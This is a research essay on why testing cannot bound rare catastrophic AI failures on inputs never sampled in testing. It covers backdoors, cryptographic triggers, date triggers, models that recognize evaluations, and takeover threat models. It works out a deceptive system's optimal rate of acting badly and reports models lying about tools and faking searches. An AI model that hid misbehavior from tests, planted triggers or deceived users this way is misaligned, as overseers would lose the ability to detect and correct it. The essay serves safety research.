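Drawing more test inputs from P cannot show how a model behaves on the uncovered part of Q. Suppose a model M has passed every test, and let M′ be a model that behaves exactly like M on every covered input and catastrophically on every uncovered one. A developer who draws inputs from P gets covered inputs with probability 1. On each of these, M and M′ produce the same output, and the catastrophe detector gives it the same label. Any procedure that uses only these results, even a randomized one, must therefore return each verdict with the same probability for both models.

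M and M′ can have very different failure probabilities in deployment. If M never fails, Q(F) is zero for M and u for M′. An upper bound that is valid for every model with 95% confidence must be at least u in 95% of test runs on M′. Test runs on M look the same as those on M′, so the bound must be at least u in 95% of those runs too. Running more tests on inputs from P does not lower this minimum.

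Nearly the same argument applies when the two models differ on inputs that have a tiny positive probability under P. Let δ be the total probability of these inputs. A run of n tests includes at least one of these inputs with probability at most nδ, so the probability of a given verdict differs between M and M′ by at most nδ. For fault B and a million tests, nδ is 10⁻³⁴.

The proof leaves open two ways to rule out M′. M and M′ must differ somewhere in their weights or code, so a procedure that examines the model itself might tell them apart. The developer might also have reason to believe that training would never produce a model like M′. That belief would rest on a theory of how training shapes behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and tests on P cannot confirm that theory, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish M from M′.

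Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use a similar pair to prove limits on learning. In domain adaptation, a learner trains on examples from one distribution and then classifies examples from another. Their learner has more information than the developer above. It gets labeled examples from the training distribution and an unlabeled sample of the inputs it will meet in use. Ben-David and colleagues construct two labeling rules that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on all the inputs in use, so any classifier's error rates on those inputs under the two rules add up to 1. For at least one of the rules, the learner therefore has at least an even chance of choosing a classifier with an error rate of one half or more.

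They examine three assumptions that might rescue the learner:

- The correct label for a given input is the same in training and in use. Researchers call this covariate shift.
- The two distributions give similar probabilities to every set in a certain family of simple sets.
- Some classifier from a known, limited class does well on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when the two distributions are similar and some classifier does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift.

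This matters for failure probabilities because covariate shift is the only one of the three assumptions that holds automatically. If the model and the detector stay the same, an input that causes a failure in testing also causes one in deployment. But the developer learns nothing from this about inputs that never came up in testing. The other two assumptions would help with those inputs. If the developer knew that F belonged to a simple family of sets, and that P and Q gave every set in the family similar probabilities, then Q(F) would be close to P(F). However, the two could still differ by an additive error, as with total variation, and an error of 1% is just as useless for bounding the probability of a catastrophe.

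One of their examples shows how similarity can mislead. The training inputs are the odd multiples of a small number, all labeled 0, and the inputs in use are the even multiples, all labeled 1. Because the points alternate along a line, each interval has nearly the same probability under both distributions, so comparing them by intervals reveals almost no difference. Yet no input in use could have appeared in training. Deployment prompts might likewise match the test prompts in subject, length and language but differ in some detail that the comparison ignores.

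Reweighting the training examples to resemble the inputs in use is not a general remedy. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data and the same distribution of inputs in use. Reweighting lowers the error rate from 1 to 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other, and nothing available to the learner distinguishes the two. In a later abstract, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner report that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. This is discouraging for systems that accept almost any text.

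### Where a figure for the uncovered mass could come from

If R is the largest density ratio among covered inputs, the full bound is

Q(F) ≤ R·P(F) + u.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a learning bound that also includes a measure of how far the two supports fail to overlap, though this quantity is harder to determine than to define.

Real traffic can be used to bound u. If a million independent deployment prompts are all covered, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on u. But a developer who has those prompts can also run the system on them. If it never fails, the same rule gives the same bound on Q(F) directly, without R or u. Traffic data is good evidence about the period it comes from, but the difficult part of bounding u is accounting for inputs that arrive later.

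Engineers of nuclear protection systems approach the problem by listing the kinds of events that can occur. These systems shut down a reactor when a plant incident pushes temperature, pressure or some other quantity out of its safe range. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, ask what happens to a bound when incidents occur in different proportions in operation than in testing. If engineers run n_i tests without failure on class i, and that class makes up a fraction p_i of real incidents, then the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is approximately

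3 × (the largest value of p_i/n_i).

This bound is the usual 3/N for N total tests, multiplied by the highest ratio of any class's share of real incidents to its share of the tests. That ratio is R, computed for classes instead of individual inputs.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, 3,000 tests cover five classes, and the smallest class gets only 6 tests, or 0.2% of the total. If real incidents fall into the classes in the same proportions as the tests, the bound is about 0.001. If the small class makes up 10.2% of real incidents instead, the formula gives 0.0509, 51 times as high, and an exact calculation gives 0.0401. Another 300 tests of the small class bring the bound down to about 0.0022, and 300 more for each of the five classes restore the original 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo also describe a class with an estimated probability of one in a million and an uncertainty of one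 in 10,000, which could make the bound about 100 times worse. For 50 such rare classes, they suggest a minimum of five tests each. This adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 that a developer already needs to show a failure probability below 0.001 with 99% confidence.

Under their method, a class with no tests could have a failure probability of 1, so its entire share of real incidents goes into the bound. This share is the uncovered mass, and engineers can calculate it if they know the class exists. Nuclear engineers work from a list of postulated incidents, with estimates of how often each occurs. Nobody has such a list for the prompts a general-purpose language model will receive, and an "everything else" category would need a probability that no test can supply. The tests within each class must also be representative. A million tests from a class called "prompts with a reference number"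 could still miss fault B.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) avoids listing inputs by tracking how often each segment of a program's code runs. In some cases this gives a maximum failure rate that holds however people's use of the program changes. The method works best when unusual inputs run rarely used code. A neural network performs much the same calculations on every input, so counting the parts that have run would reveal little about which inputs the tests have missed.

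Another possibility is to measure the shift after release. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, attach a detector to an image-recognition system to flag inputs unlike its training data. They then correct the share of flagged inputs for the detector's known errors:

estimated share of shifted inputs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

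Suppose the detector catches 90% of shifted images, raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones, and flags 1.5% of all images. The estimated share of shifted images is then (1.5% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or about 0.56%. If the true false alarm rate were 1.5%, the correct estimate would be zero. In tests on five datasets, estimates of the system's accuracy were typically off by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Estimates that accurate are useful for deciding whether a medical scanner needs recalibration, but they are much too coarse for a failure that must not happen even once in a billion uses. The detection rate also comes from shifts that the researchers already had examples of, and a detector that catches 90% of blurred images might catch none of the dangerous inputs. A warning that arrives with a dangerous input helps only if it stops the system from acting.

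### When the calculation itself may be wrong

What remains is judgment, and here the tiny numbers need particular care. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is always conditional on the calculation being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

Pr(X) = Pr(X | A) Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A) Pr(not A).

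In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

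Their main example is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists calculated that the chance of its creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the original bound held, but only by luck. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the later Large Hadron Collider.

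Fault B's 10⁻⁴⁰ is likewise only Pr(X | A), where A includes the assumption that the reference numbers stay random. Even a one in a million chance that this assumption fails and the number gets into a prompt would make the total risk far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. For the same reason, a developer who thinks u might be 10⁻⁶ gains almost nothing by improving the estimate of R·P(F) from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁰.

Averaging over such possibilities can hide whether failures would occur singly or in large numbers. If an update has a one in a million chance of putting fault B's number into one prompt in a thousand, the average failure probability is 10⁻⁹. Over a billion uses, that gives one expected failure, the same as for a fault that strikes at random once in a billion prompts. But the update will almost certainly cause no failures, and if it does cause any, it will cause about a million.

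Ord and colleagues answer several objections, including that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. That is possible for moderate estimates, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. Another objection is that the argument applies to their own paper. They accept this and calculate that even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the risk in their example would be about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the report's figure.

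A third objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the situation is hopeless. The reply is that independent arguments can each limit the risk that remains if another is wrong, as in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. If the black holes did not evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which would rule out the dangerous kind. If that argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

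A developer could do something similar for fault B by adding a check that rejects any reference number it has already processed. This check would work even if the numbers were not random, and it would cut the million failures to one.

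## How inputs come to have effectively zero probability in testing

Fault B's trigger is an arbitrary number, and a developer who learned that number could test it in a second. Other inputs are harder to test. It may not yet be possible to compute the input, or the input may depend on events that haven't happened. The system may distinguish every test from real use. Or the situation may arise only because people are using the system. All these inputs fall in the uncovered part of the deployment distribution.

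### Puzzles that nobody can solve yet

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave an example that he called silly but researchers still use. A system picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the factors of the number RSA-2048. It behaves well until it sees a solution and badly from then on, in one retelling by carrying out a coup.

RSA-2048 is the product of two secret primes, one of a series of numbers that RSA Security published as a factoring challenge. It has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. Each of its prime factors has 1,024 binary digits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ strings of that length, so a random one is a factor with probability 2/2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Any computer can check a proposed factor almost instantly with a single division.

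A system with fault B must store its trigger number in some form to compare it with the input, so a tester might be able to extract the number. A system triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 needs only RSA-2048, which is public, and the ability to divide. A tester could understand this second system perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers it.

A language model could in principle write any string, including the factors, because it gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero. But a model with no information about the factors does no better than a random guess. Even if it wrote only primes of the right length, the chance would rise only to about 10⁻³⁰⁵, because roughly one in 700 numbers of this size is prime.

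Even a cleverer generator is very unlikely to produce a factor of RSA-2048 if factoring the number takes more computation than anyone has. Suppose that a language model, a red team or any other process wrote down a factor with probability p per attempt. Somebody could then factor the number by running the process about 1/p times and dividing RSA-2048 by each output. So p must be too small to matter for any process that people have enough computation to run. This applies to every sampling distribution that a developer could use, and to attackers too, until someone factors the number.

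Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Some of these conditions may be impossible to satisfy. A hash function, for instance, turns a text of any length into a short string of scrambled bits. Hilton notes that hash functions are quick to compute but hard to run backward, so a tester can't quickly find a text that hashes to a long string of zeros. For a 512-bit hash, a random text gives all zeros with probability about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. With RSA-2048, the tester knows that a triggering input exists, because mathematicians have shown that the number is not prime. Nobody has a similar proof for the hash, so the tester can't tell whether any input would trigger the system's bad behavior.

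If no one ever finds such a text, the second system is as harmless as the first. A trigger that is impossible in testing causes failures only if it becomes possible later, and people are trying to factor large numbers.

### How an unreachable input becomes common

This happened to a smaller number in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits and is the largest number in the RSA series that anyone has factored. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, dates the result to September 3 and the previous record, for RSA-250, to February 2020. Gudipati's entry, which gives all 130 digits, appeared on a public website about prime numbers on September 4.

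Suppose a system had a behavior that only the factors of RSA-260 could trigger. In August, no tester could have triggered it, since a random 130-digit string had a chance of about 10⁻¹³⁰ of being right. By the second week of September, anyone could have triggered it by pasting in a social media post that contained the factors. A system that browses the web might have come across them without anyone entering them.

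Lu has not explained his method. Scientific American guesses that he sampled primes at random until one divided RSA-260, but there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, so he must have used something much better. The magazine quotes a member of the team that factored RSA-250, who expects RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, which reportedly took several months on tens of thousands of computers.

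RSA-2048 is much harder to factor than RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*), because the work grows very quickly with length. No ordinary computer is likely to factor RSA-2048 soon. A large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and the estimated size of the machine has fallen fast. Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, reports that the Google researcher Craig Gidney reduced the estimate from about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to fewer than one million running for less than a week.

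Estimates from 2026 are lower still, although they assume different kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts the requirement for RSA-2048 at 67,000 to 102,000 qubits, depending on how many operations run in parallel. The 10,000 in the title is not the figure for RSA-2048. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, use more qubits but split them among linked modules, which takes only 16% longer than a single large machine would. The newest and lowest figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which calculates that 22,593 qubits of a special superconducting type could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days.

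That calculation assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs. According to *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* in UA.News, the qubits would have to avoid these errors for 100 years, while the researchers' company, Alice & Bob, has achieved an average of 44 minutes. If the errors occurred about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Nobody has built such a machine, and the estimate has not been peer reviewed. The largest existing array has 6,100 qubits and isn't a working computer.

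A developer therefore can't assume the input will never occur, even though this evidence doesn't show when RSA-2048 will be factored. When somebody finds the factors, the news will probably spread as quickly as Lu's post did, and copies of a system around the world could see it within days of one another. A trigger of this kind would then cause many failures at once after years without any.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

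In Christiano's example, nobody has the trigger until somebody solves the puzzle. A dishonest person who trains a model for someone else could instead keep a secret key for producing triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, can escape every efficient test.

In one hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it alter a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank checks the classifier on applications it had set aside, finds it accurate, and puts it to use. The company can then sell its alterations to applicants.

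Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two kinds of examiner:

- An examiner who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Here, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Even an examiner who has seen altered inputs cannot make a new one.
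- An examiner who has the complete network and its training data. This result covers two particular training methods, and in both the trainer tampers only with the random numbers that go into training. For the method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For a network with a single hidden layer, it assumes that it is hard to find a certain kind of sparse pattern hidden in random data.

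The argument about M and M′, the two models that differ only on inputs outside P, took P as fixed. The result about the first examiner goes further, because this examiner can choose any inputs, each in light of the earlier answers, and still won't find a difference. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if the backdoored classifier is as accurate as an honest one, the backdoored inputs "must have vanishing density" in the ordinary data, meaning that their probability under P is close to zero.

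Some ordinary precautions are unreliable. The bank could train the classifier a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. It could also add random noise to every application before classifying it. This works if the bank knows roughly how much the company's alterations change an application, but a company that expected the noise could make larger alterations.

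These theorems concern what a malicious trainer can do. They don't show that such backdoors arise by accident or that anyone has planted one in a large language model. The result about signatures doesn't cover an examiner who reads the model's code, since that examiner might see the signature check. The stronger result does cover such an examiner, but it applies to training methods much simpler than those behind current chatbots.

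An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In the attack Kaneko considers, V affects training only through labels that mark each example as a trigger or not. If the trained model follows V with a low error rate, the training procedure must have learned V from those labels, so this attack can't implant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with an equally large labeled sample can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of V.

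Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made learning the rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem's important assumption for never-sampled inputs is that the defender has labeled examples of triggers, drawn from the same distribution that the attacker used. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate question. A tester who has never seen a trigger has no such examples, so the theorem doesn't help find one. It also doesn't rule out Christiano's example, because a system that could already do arithmetic and make plans would not need to see labeled factors to decide to wait for one.

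### Events that have not happened yet

In Hilton's example, which needs no cryptography, a system works out what year it is each time it gets an input, perhaps from the dates on news articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want unless it concludes that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something completely different. Hubinger notes that a model trained on web text can use the date as a good clue to whether training is over, so the date is an obvious thing for such a system to check.

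A tester can easily change the date on an article to 2032, but the rest of the article will still describe an earlier time. Hilton expects an intelligent system to notice inconsistencies like this and work out that it is being tested. If the tester invents a new president, the system may find the choice unlikely. The tester has to get every detail right because a single mistake can reveal the test.

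Suppose each invented detail has a 97% chance of looking genuine, independently of the others. A short article with 20 details then has about a 54% chance of passing as genuine. For a collection of web pages with 2,000 details, the chance is below 10⁻²⁶, so random testing will effectively never produce one that passes. In practice, details are not independent, and a system might overlook most of them, so these numbers show only how the difficulty grows with the amount of material.

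The system can verify a factor of RSA-2048, but, like the testers, it doesn't know what 2032 will be like. It can judge only whether material supposedly from 2032 is plausible and consistent, so a good enough forgery would pass. Whether testers can make one depends on their skill compared with the system's, and they will probably find it harder as systems improve. Hilton proposes randomizing the details that testers are unsure of, which would give them more chances to make a forgery that passes.

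A system could also wait for a particular event it has predicted. In a footnote to its essay on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center mentions a forecast based on "arcane sociological principles". Testers who didn't know about the prediction would have no reason to include that event in a test, even if they could easily write a convincing report of it.

In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied simple triggers of this kind in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They found that language models could distinguish headlines about past events from headlines that postdated their training, and that a simple classifier using the models' internal values could do so with 90% accuracy. They then trained models to misbehave when shown headlines from after the training cutoff, and found that ordinary safety training was effective at removing this behavior. That was encouraging, but the models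 were small by today's standards, and the researchers had planted the behavior. Safety training might be less effective on a system that had its own reasons for waiting.

The headlines in that experiment were also real. A developer whose training data ends in January and who tests the system in September has eight months of true news to show it. This test will reveal a system that switches as soon as it sees anything later than its training data, but not one that switches only when it sees news from 2032, because the developer has no true news from after the day of the test. Repeating the test after release would let the developer use newer headlines, but a system that switches at the first convincing sign of 2032 might see that sign in ordinary use before the next test.

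### Tests that the system recognizes

The date is only one of many clues that a system is being tested. Test prompts may be tidier than real ones or use placeholder names for people, and an agent may find fewer files than a real company would have. If a system behaves badly only when a situation looks real, testing can reveal this behavior only when the system misclassifies a test as real use. A developer may run a million tests without this ever happening.

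The system can go undetected in testing even if it is usually unsure whether it is in a test, as long as it is almost never wrong when it is extremely confident that a situation is real. Suppose it acts badly only when it is that confident, which happens in one real conversation in 1,000 but only one test in 100 million. The density ratio for these inputs is then 100,000. A million tests would expose the system with a probability of about 1%, while a billion uses would cause about a million failures.

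Published measurements of how well models distinguish tests from real use mostly concern average accuracy. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort about 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one test and one real example, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. To bound deployment failures, we would need to know how often a model would be confident and wrong, and we can't infer that from this result or from GPT-5.2's success at spotting OpenAI's traditional test sets.

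Other researchers count how often the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions that it might be in a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, found that the share of reasoning that mentioned this rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. This shows that a model can come to mention tests more often without anyone intending to teach it to. But the increase may occur because the model writes more overall, and a model may also detect a test without writing that down.

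The percentages also don't show whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The same study examined this separately and found evidence that awareness of a test made covert actions less common. Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test.

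Those findings give a developer good reason to suspect that failure probabilities measured in recognizable tests are too low. They are not evidence that the models had a plan for deployment. A model might behave more carefully in a test just because the scenario resembles its training on honesty. The findings also cover only misbehavior that was common enough to count, so we cannot use them to draw conclusions about behavior that never appears in tests.

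Hubinger thinks it would be difficult for a developer to remove the problem by making tests indistinguishable from real use, because this seems to require that there be no detectable difference at all, and a deceptively aligned system would be looking for one. Even if a developer managed this, the system could still act badly at random, on the chance that its first bad act would come after release. Hubinger works out the best strategy for a system whose only goal is to act badly at least once in deployment.

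Suppose there are T tests and D uses, that the system behaves well on each input with probability p, and that one bad act in testing ends the plan. The chance that the system passes every test and then acts in deployment is

p^T × (1 − p^D),

which is largest when p^D = T/(T + D). With a million tests and a billion uses, the system should act badly about once in 145 million inputs. It then succeeds more than 99% of the time. With three billion tests for the same billion uses, its best chance drops to about 11%, and with 100 billion tests to about 0.4%.

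More testing helps in this case because the system cannot choose when to act. If it can recognize tests reliably, its chance of success stays near 100% however many tests the developer runs. Making tests more realistic is therefore very valuable, even if it doesn't make the system safer by itself, because ordinary statistics then apply again. OpenAI's replay of past conversations is one attempt to make tests more realistic.

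### Situations that deployment creates

Releasing a system can change the inputs it receives, though we have so far treated the deployment distribution as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) formalizes this problem. In one of its examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges higher interest to those it considers risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. The bank's model therefore influences the data later used to evaluate it.

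In the notation used here, the deployment distribution becomes Q_M, because it depends on the model M. A developer who measures failures under the distribution that an older model produced has measured them under the wrong Q. Perdomo and colleagues ask what happens if the developer keeps releasing a model, collecting the new data and retraining. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that it produces itself. Retraining leads to a stable model if

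ε < γ/β,

where ε is how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply curved the training loss is, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Put simply, the process settles down if people's reactions to the model are weak enough.

The theorem is useful for credit scores, where a bank can tolerate some errors while it retrains. It offers less protection against rare catastrophes, because a developer may not get to retrain after the first one, and because the training loss of a large neural network does not have the simple curved shape that the theorem requires. The measure of how far the data move, which is the average distance over which probability has to shift, is also a poor guide to coverage. If the inputs move from the odd multiples of a small number to the neighboring even ones, this distance is tiny, yet none of the new inputs could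 have come up under the old distribution.

General-purpose AI systems could create new inputs. Once many people use a system, its copies may start exchanging messages with each other or reading web pages that other copies wrote. Customers may connect it to equipment that nobody considered when writing the tests. Good test results can also lead people to trust a system and so give it more access and less supervision. The developer may then have good evidence about a closely supervised assistant but very little about the same system running a department. If a test before release reveals a fault and the developer retrains the system, the new version will also meet inputs that the old one would not have.

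Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes an extreme case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that developers cannot train a dangerously capable system by letting it act, seeing whether it kills or deceives its operators, and correcting it if it does. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones. He adds that humanity has to get this right on the first critical try, because a failure then would leave nobody able to try again.

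A developer cannot include a real opportunity for takeover in the tests, because if the system could succeed, running the test would carry the very risk it was meant to measure. The developer can only run tests in which a takeover would fail, and no number of these will sample a real opportunity. A system capable enough to take over may also be able to notice that an attempt would fail in the test.

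Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Weaker systems will misbehave without ending the world, and researchers can study how this happens and which methods prevent it. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), questions whether the critical moment has to come. He thinks it is plausible that no single AI system will ever be in a position to take over by itself, and that this is worth working toward. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which many systems could take over if they acted together.

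Imitations may also be more useful than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Xu's point that a deceptive system will occasionally be wrong about whether it is being tested applies here too. If a fake opportunity has even a small chance of fooling the system, a takeover attempt has a positive probability under P. A system that wanted power would also often have reason to take smaller opportunities along the way, some of which developers can safely offer it. It could decline all of these only if it was patient and almost never made a mistake.

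Christiano's reply seems right about research in general, but it doesn't restore the kind of bound that testing gives for fault A. Experiments on weaker systems can support a theory of how AI systems behave when the stakes change. A developer's confidence about the first real opportunity then comes from that theory, and no number of additional harmless tests would show that the theory still holds there. Carlsmith's proposal would instead reduce the probability of the dangerous input under Q, so the developer would have less need to know how the system would respond to it.

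### What the developer is missing

The Alignment Research Center essay describes two hard cases, unknown inputs and inputs that testers cannot make. Hilton's redated newspapers illustrate a third, inputs that testers can write but cannot make convincing. Testers need different kinds of help with these cases.

Tests omit some inputs because the developer has not thought of them. Examples include an event that the system has predicted without disclosing the prediction, and loan applications altered by a bank's dishonest contractor. Many situations that deployment creates are also in this group, because nobody foresaw the use that led to them. The developer could easily construct some of these inputs if somebody described them. A wider variety of tests might include one by luck, and examining the system itself might reveal which inputs would trigger a change in its behavior.

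The factors of RSA-2048 are a clear example of an input that the developer knows of but cannot construct, even with more imagination or a larger test. The trigger for a backdoor that depends on a digital signature is similar once the bank suspects that the backdoor exists, except that the contractor can produce the trigger at any time. An input can leave this category overnight, as the factors of RSA-260 did when Lu posted one of them. A developer who keeps a list of such puzzles could test each solution as soon as it appeared, but deployed systems might receive it just as soon.

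A developer can construct news from 2032, an office invented for a test, or a fake chance to seize power, but perhaps not convincingly. A real opportunity for takeover is slightly different, since a developer might be able to create one but must not. The developer's chances of eliciting the dangerous behavior with fakes depend on how well the system can detect them. Better forgeries raise the probability of that behavior under P, even if they are imperfect. If one forgery in a million fools the system, the behavior's trigger has become a rare input, and three million independent attempts would have a 95% chance of exposing the behavior.

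## Choosing test distributions that cover deployment

Drawing more inputs from a fixed P never reaches the uncovered part of deployment, but a developer is free to change P. The earlier bound shows the tradeoff:

Q(F) ≤ R·P(F) + u.

Spreading P over more kinds of input reduces u, the share of deployment inputs that testing could not have produced. But the probabilities in P must sum to 1, so a wider P gives familiar inputs less probability, and R, the largest density ratio, rises. A developer can keep R small by matching real use as closely as possible, or accept a huge R and try to show that P(F) is tiny.

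### Replaying real conversations

A representative sample of last month's conversations is usually the best available guide to next month's. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 reports scores on conversations modeled on difficult cases from real traffic, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 failed on 19% of a set of challenging harassment prompts taken from production, but produced harassing content in 56 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use, a rate about 340 times lower.

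In December 2025, Williams and two coauthors described tests on representative traffic, which they called "production evaluations". OpenAI piloted them for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.2. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI cautioned that the results reflected one point in time, because both the traffic and the company's own processing change. The full study, which followed that summer, compares forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates in about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks of use. The table gives some of the results in incidents per 100,000 replies.

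| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast anticipated the tripling of lies about tools, which no one could have predicted from the old rate alone. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Like most of the largest errors, this one appears to have come mainly from the imperfect copy of the production environment.

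A simpler method is to assume that every rate will match the previous model's. Replay was more accurate than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Forecasts matter more when rates change, and Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the true rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The researchers finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and they later corrected two errors in the figures they used for comparison. The evidence is good for common misbehavior, but a developer would be unwise to rely on such a forecast without a margin of at least 20-fold.

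They also searched the new traffic for untracked kinds of misbehavior and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about one conversation in 35,000. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search would detect any kind that appeared ten times. A catastrophe that must not happen even once in a billion uses could be far too rare for this search to rule out.

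Older conversations are less useful than recent ones but still informative. WildChat is a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of them gave forecasts for the GPT-5 series that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic.

### What past traffic cannot contain

Replay regenerates only one reply, so the test never includes the user's response to it. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns, but their early experiments studied misbehavior common enough to count. An agent that works for hours creates many of its own later inputs, few of which appear in the record of an older model's work.

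The researchers addressed part of this problem with about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. They wanted to see how GPT-5.5 would handle the same tasks, but an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm they were trying to forecast, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the day of the task, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

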